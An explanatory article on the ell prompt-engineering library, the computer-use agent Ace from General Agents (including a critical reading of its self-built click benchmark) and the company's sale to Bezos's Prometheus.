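Guss said he wanted to build "the PyTorch of prompt engineering". Prompt engineering means rewording a model's instructions until the results improve. PyTorch is a widely used library for building neural networks. A researcher describes a network in ordinary Python, and PyTorch calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the error. With ell, a programmer likewise writes ordinary Python, and the library sends the prompts, stores them and records how they change.

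ell keeps the records but leaves the programmer to decide what to try next to improve a prompt, whereas PyTorch calculates which way to adjust a network.

### Prompts as programs

A chat model usually receives a system message, which contains standing instructions, and a user message, which contains the request. Ell builds both from a single Python function. Its page on PyPI, the main public site for sharing Python packages, gives an example called `hello`:

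- The function's docstring, a note that normally explains the code to other programmers, becomes the system message. Here it tells the model to be a helpful assistant that writes in lower case.
- The function's return value becomes the user message. The code reverses whatever name it receives and puts it into a request for a poem.
- A line above the function names the model, GPT-4o, and turns the function into a call to that model.

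Running `hello("sama")` therefore sends the request "Say hello to amas with a poem." The programmer gets back the model's poem, not the request. ("sama" is the online handle of OpenAI's Sam Altman.)

The model receives the name "amas" instead of "sama", although "amas" appears nowhere in the code. This illustrates the description of prompts in ell's documentation as "programs, not strings", since the prompt includes all the code that produces the text. Ell's term for such a function is "language model program".

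Ell also accepts images, audio and video. In another example on PyPI, a program sends the model a webcam picture and asks it to say in fewer than five words what the person is doing. The sample answer, "they are holding a book", is one word over the limit, which ell can't enforce.

### Keeping track of changes

People who write prompts often try dozens of small variations and lose track of which one worked. Ell automatically saves each version of a prompt on the programmer's computer, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, writes a short description of what changed. Ell's PyPI page compares this to checkpointing, which means saving copies of a neural network during training so that researchers can go back to an earlier one.

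Saving only the function's text would miss some changes. Suppose `hello` called a helper function that chose the kind of poem, and someone edited the helper to ask for a limerick instead of a sonnet. The code of `hello` would look the same, but the model would get a different request.

Ell handles this by examining the function's lexical closure, which is the function together with the other code and values it refers to. Changing a helper changes the closure, so ell records a new version of `hello`. According to AgentWiki, changing the wording or the model's settings also creates a new version. However, ell can't detect changes the model provider makes. If OpenAI updates the model behind the name "GPT-4o", an unchanged program can start giving different answers.

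Ell studio, a companion tool that runs in a web browser, displays these records. It lists a project's language model programs, shows the differences between versions, and keeps a history of each call and how long it took. It also draws the connections between programs, for example when one writes a poem that another summarises.

### ICE and DSPy

Ell was built around "language model programs", a phrase that Ought, a non-profit research lab, had already used for ICE, a Python library it released in 2022. ICE helps programmers break a task into many small model calls, such as finding the relevant paragraphs of a paper and then answering a question from them. Ought wanted people to be able to check how a system reached its answer instead of judging the answer alone. It used ICE in its work on Elicit, a research assistant.

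ICE and ell both let a programmer inspect a chain of model calls. ICE focused on the steps within one run, while ell mainly added a history of the program's versions.

DSPy, a library that began at Stanford, is closer to PyTorch in that it improves prompts automatically. The programmer specifies the inputs and outputs, then supplies some examples and a rule for scoring answers. DSPy tries different instructions and worked examples and keeps the combination that scores best.

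This is an advantage when a program can check the answers, but it helps much less with a poem or a polite email, where the scoring rule may be harder to write than the prompt. BASALT's organisers had the same problem writing a scoring rule for scenic views. For such tasks, someone has to read and compare the outputs, and ell makes that easier.

### Early interest, then silence

Ell attracted attention quickly. By November 2024 it had 5,266 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, and had accepted 81 sets of changes. Its star count put it in the top 2% of projects covered by RepositoryStats, according to the site's page *MadcowD / ell*. Stars indicate interest, but none of these figures measures how many people built something with ell.

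Growth then slowed sharply. Ell had 5,492 stars at the end of 2024 and 5,871 by May 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms and SourcePulse's *ell by MadcowD*.

The ell project now looks dormant. *ell-ai*, a page by the software-security company Socket, already listed version 0.0.17 in March 2025, and that was still the latest release on PyPI in October 2026. In May 2026, beam's *MadcowD/ell* listed 46 contributors, dated the last code change to about a year earlier, and labelled the project "dying". Guss doesn't appear to have announced an end to it. Development slowed while General Agents was preparing its first product, which may explain the slowdown.

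### General Agents

Accounts of who founded General Agents differ. SiliconANGLE and Dataconomy's *Jeff Bezos's AI just bought an agent that can control your PC* (2025) name Guss and Sherjil Ozair, a former Google DeepMind researcher, as the two founders. PYMNTS's *Jeff Bezos' AI Startup Acquires Computer Agent Maker General Agents* says Ozair founded the company in 2024 and doesn't mention Guss. Ozair, the chief executive, also called himself "the founder" online.

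All three outlets were relaying the same report by *Wired*, so agreement between two of them is weak evidence against the third. The accounts may also be compatible, since startups often give the title of co-founder to someone who joins early. It is reasonable to call Guss a co-founder, though Ozair may have started the company alone.

General Agents said its mission was to "liberate humanity from digital labor", by which it meant routine work such as filling in forms and copying information between programs. In April 2025 it released an early version of Ace, a computer-use agent. Autark's *General Agents* linked to a demonstration that Guss posted on X. There seems to be no public record of which parts of Ace he built.

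Ace receives a picture of the screen and the user's instruction, predicts the next mouse click or keystroke, carries it out, and repeats with the updated screen. Because it uses the same controls as a person, it can in principle operate any program, including one that offers software no other way to connect.

According to the company's product page for Ace, software specialists and experts in various fields trained it on over a million tasks. Ozair explained that the staff recorded their screens and their mouse and keyboard activity, and that the company turned the recordings into data for "behavior cloning", another name for imitation learning. MineRL had collected similar data from Minecraft players.

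### How fast and how accurate

General Agents claimed that Ace was faster and more accurate than its rivals. It based this claim on a test it had built itself and published on the *showdown clicks* page of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data.

The company recorded people using Mac computers in late 2024 and collected 5,679 left clicks, of which it released 557. Each item has a screenshot, an instruction such as "change number of adults to 3", and a rectangle around the correct button. A model passes if its click lands inside the rectangle. For the "adults" item, the rectangle covers a thousandth of the screen.

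| System | Correct clicks | Time per click |
|---|---|---|
| Ace, medium model | 77.6% | 0.5 seconds |
| Ace, small model | 72.9% | 0.3 seconds |
| OpenAI's Operator | 64.3% | 6.4 seconds |
| UI-TARS | 54.4% | 2.0 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.7% | 9.7 seconds |
| GPT-4o with OmniParser | 51.7% | 12.6 seconds |
| GPT-4o alone | 5.2% | 2.5 seconds |

GPT-4o's score rose tenfold when it was used with OmniParser, a Microsoft tool that finds and labels the buttons and other items in a screenshot. On its own, GPT-4o could apparently interpret many of the instructions but couldn't point to the right place on the screen. This suggests why a specialised model was useful in early 2025.

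Ace's lead over Operator is too large to be explained by chance in which clicks were sampled. The medium Ace model scored 13 percentage points higher than Operator, and the margin of error was about four points either way. But General Agents made both Ace and the test. If it collected the test clicks in the same way as its training recordings, then Ace, unlike its rivals, was trained on material very similar to the test.

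The speed comparison is also uneven. General Agents ran Ace on its own service, ran UI-TARS and OmniParser on rented servers, and used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through those companies' services. It acknowledged that demand, hardware and location affect the times. Still, these differences seem unlikely to explain all of the twelvefold gap between Ace and Operator.

A more basic limitation is that the score measures single clicks, while users want finished tasks. If a task takes ten clicks and each has an independent 77.6% chance of being right, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.776¹⁰, or about 8%. The same calculation gives about 1% for Operator. Real agents can notice and correct mistakes, so these figures don't estimate how often either one succeeded, but they show that a good click score is far from enough to make an assistant reliable.

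Hugging Face later included the test in a collection of 13 benchmarks and classed it as a test of single actions. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) recommends judging such agents by whether they complete tasks. OSWorld-Verified is one benchmark that does this. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led it in August 2026 with 86.0%, according to Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards*. General Agents doesn't seem to have published a score for Ace on any benchmark of this kind.

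### Users' objections

Ace got a mixed reception on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, where huerne's post *Ace* drew 21 comments. Several people praised its speed. Others found a demonstration of it helping with recruitment very odd, and one of them wondered if the product was satire.

The most detailed objection came from the user joshstrange, who argued that booking a trip means reading dozens of listings and weighing fees, location and amenities, rather than clicking on the first result. In joshstrange's view, an agent that might do "something stupid" would need constant supervision, so it would save little effort while risking an expensive mistake. General Agents had admitted that Ace made mistakes and shown examples. It expected more training to help, and published a chart showing accuracy as training resources grew 16-fold. Joshstrange dismissed this as hoping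 for "magic". Ozair didn't reply to these points in the thread.

When someone asked whether Ace could learn unfamiliar software, such as a finance firm's in-house programs, Ozair said it was easy to build custom agents for such software because staff only had to record themselves using it. That is practical for a large firm, but it implies that Ace would often need new recordings for new software, whereas a person can usually work out an unfamiliar program by exploring it.

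Two other good questions went unanswered. One user asked whether an agent trained on recordings would copy people's roundabout methods, a familiar weakness of imitation learning. Another asked for Ace's scores on benchmarks of complete tasks, including OSWorld.

### The sale to Prometheus

Project Prometheus became publicly known on 17 November 2025. *Jeff Bezos is reportedly becoming a CEO again* (Lichtenberg, 2025) described it as an AI startup with $6.2 billion in funding. Bezos runs it jointly with Vik Bajaj, a scientist who had worked at Google's research arm and co-founded Verily, a life-sciences company. On 26 November, news broke that Project Prometheus had bought General Agents.

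SiliconANGLE reported that the deal was believed to have happened in June, shortly after Ozair attended an AI event that Bajaj hosted. That would be about two months after Ace's release. The price is not public. Prometheus hired a "handful" of General Agents' staff, including both founders.

In *估值410亿美元，贝佐斯打造“物理世界的OpenAI”*, the Chinese technology writer 宇航猿 (2026) instead dates the purchase to November 2025. June seems more likely, because the news came out in November and the later article may have used that date.

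It is unclear why Prometheus wanted the company. PYMNTS reported that Prometheus's plans for Ace were unknown. SiliconANGLE pointed out that General Agents used a type of model that takes in images and language and produces actions, which researchers develop mainly for robots. It suggested that Prometheus might use the technology in industrial robots.

That explanation now looks weaker. In June 2026 Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion* reported that the company "isn't about robotics or automating factories". Prometheus makes tools for engineers, who do much of their work in design and simulation software, so an agent that can operate a computer could be useful to them. This is an inference from what the two companies make, and Prometheus doesn't appear to have confirmed it.

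### What Prometheus is building

Prometheus, which has dropped "Project" from its name, wants to build what Bezos and Bajaj call an "artificial general engineer". Bezos told Axios that getting 10% more thrust from an existing jet engine could take ten years, and that the company's tools should make the cycle from idea to manufactured product at least ten times faster. The company is focusing on prototyping and preparation for manufacturing. Deutscher (2026) notes in *Jeff Bezos' Prometheus raises $12B to accelerate industrial engineering projects* that it will compete with startups such as PhysicsX and with established makers of engineering software, including Autodesk.

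The company grew from about 150 employees in June 2026 to about 250 in November. It announced a $12 billion funding round in June, and in November Bezos put the total raised at about $14.5 billion. That is less than the June round and the earlier $6.2 billion combined. According to 宇航猿, the June figure included some money from earlier commitments.

Bezos and Bajaj gave more technical detail at a conference in Menlo Park, California, on 17 November 2026. Engineers usually test a design by simulating it, solving equations for heat, stress or airflow across the whole object. Setting up one simulation can take days or weeks. Prometheus is building neural networks that estimate the results much faster, along with new design software and agents that do engineering work.

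Training data is a serious obstacle, because manufacturers keep their methods secret and many old factories record very little. Bajaj said that Prometheus generates much of its own data with simulations. This doesn't require manufacturers to share their methods, but a network trained on simulations will also learn the simulations' errors. The approach may work least well for tasks such as precision metal casting. Bezos said that skilled workers there still look for cracks in X-ray images and adjust the mould from experience.

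Bezos said the system could design an analogue chip, a radio or a valve in 12 hours, a job that normally takes 10 to 20 engineers six to nine months. The company hasn't published evidence for this, and the comparison is hard to judge without knowing how much checking the designs needed. Blue Origin, Bezos's space company, is testing the tools on two projects.

In another trial, an engineer who had worked on NASA's Mars helicopter used a single prompt to ask the system to design one. It compared several layouts and chose two rotors on a single axis, much like the real aircraft. NASA's design is public and the model may have learned about it in training, which weakens the result as evidence. 宇航猿 quotes an anonymous early researcher at Prometheus who doubted the larger goal and said there is no such thing as one general engineer.

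As of November 2026, Prometheus had not announced a release date for its product. It is unclear whether Guss still works there. The latest report that places him at the company is SiliconANGLE's from November 2025. 宇航猿's article a year later mentions Ozair and General Agents but not Guss.
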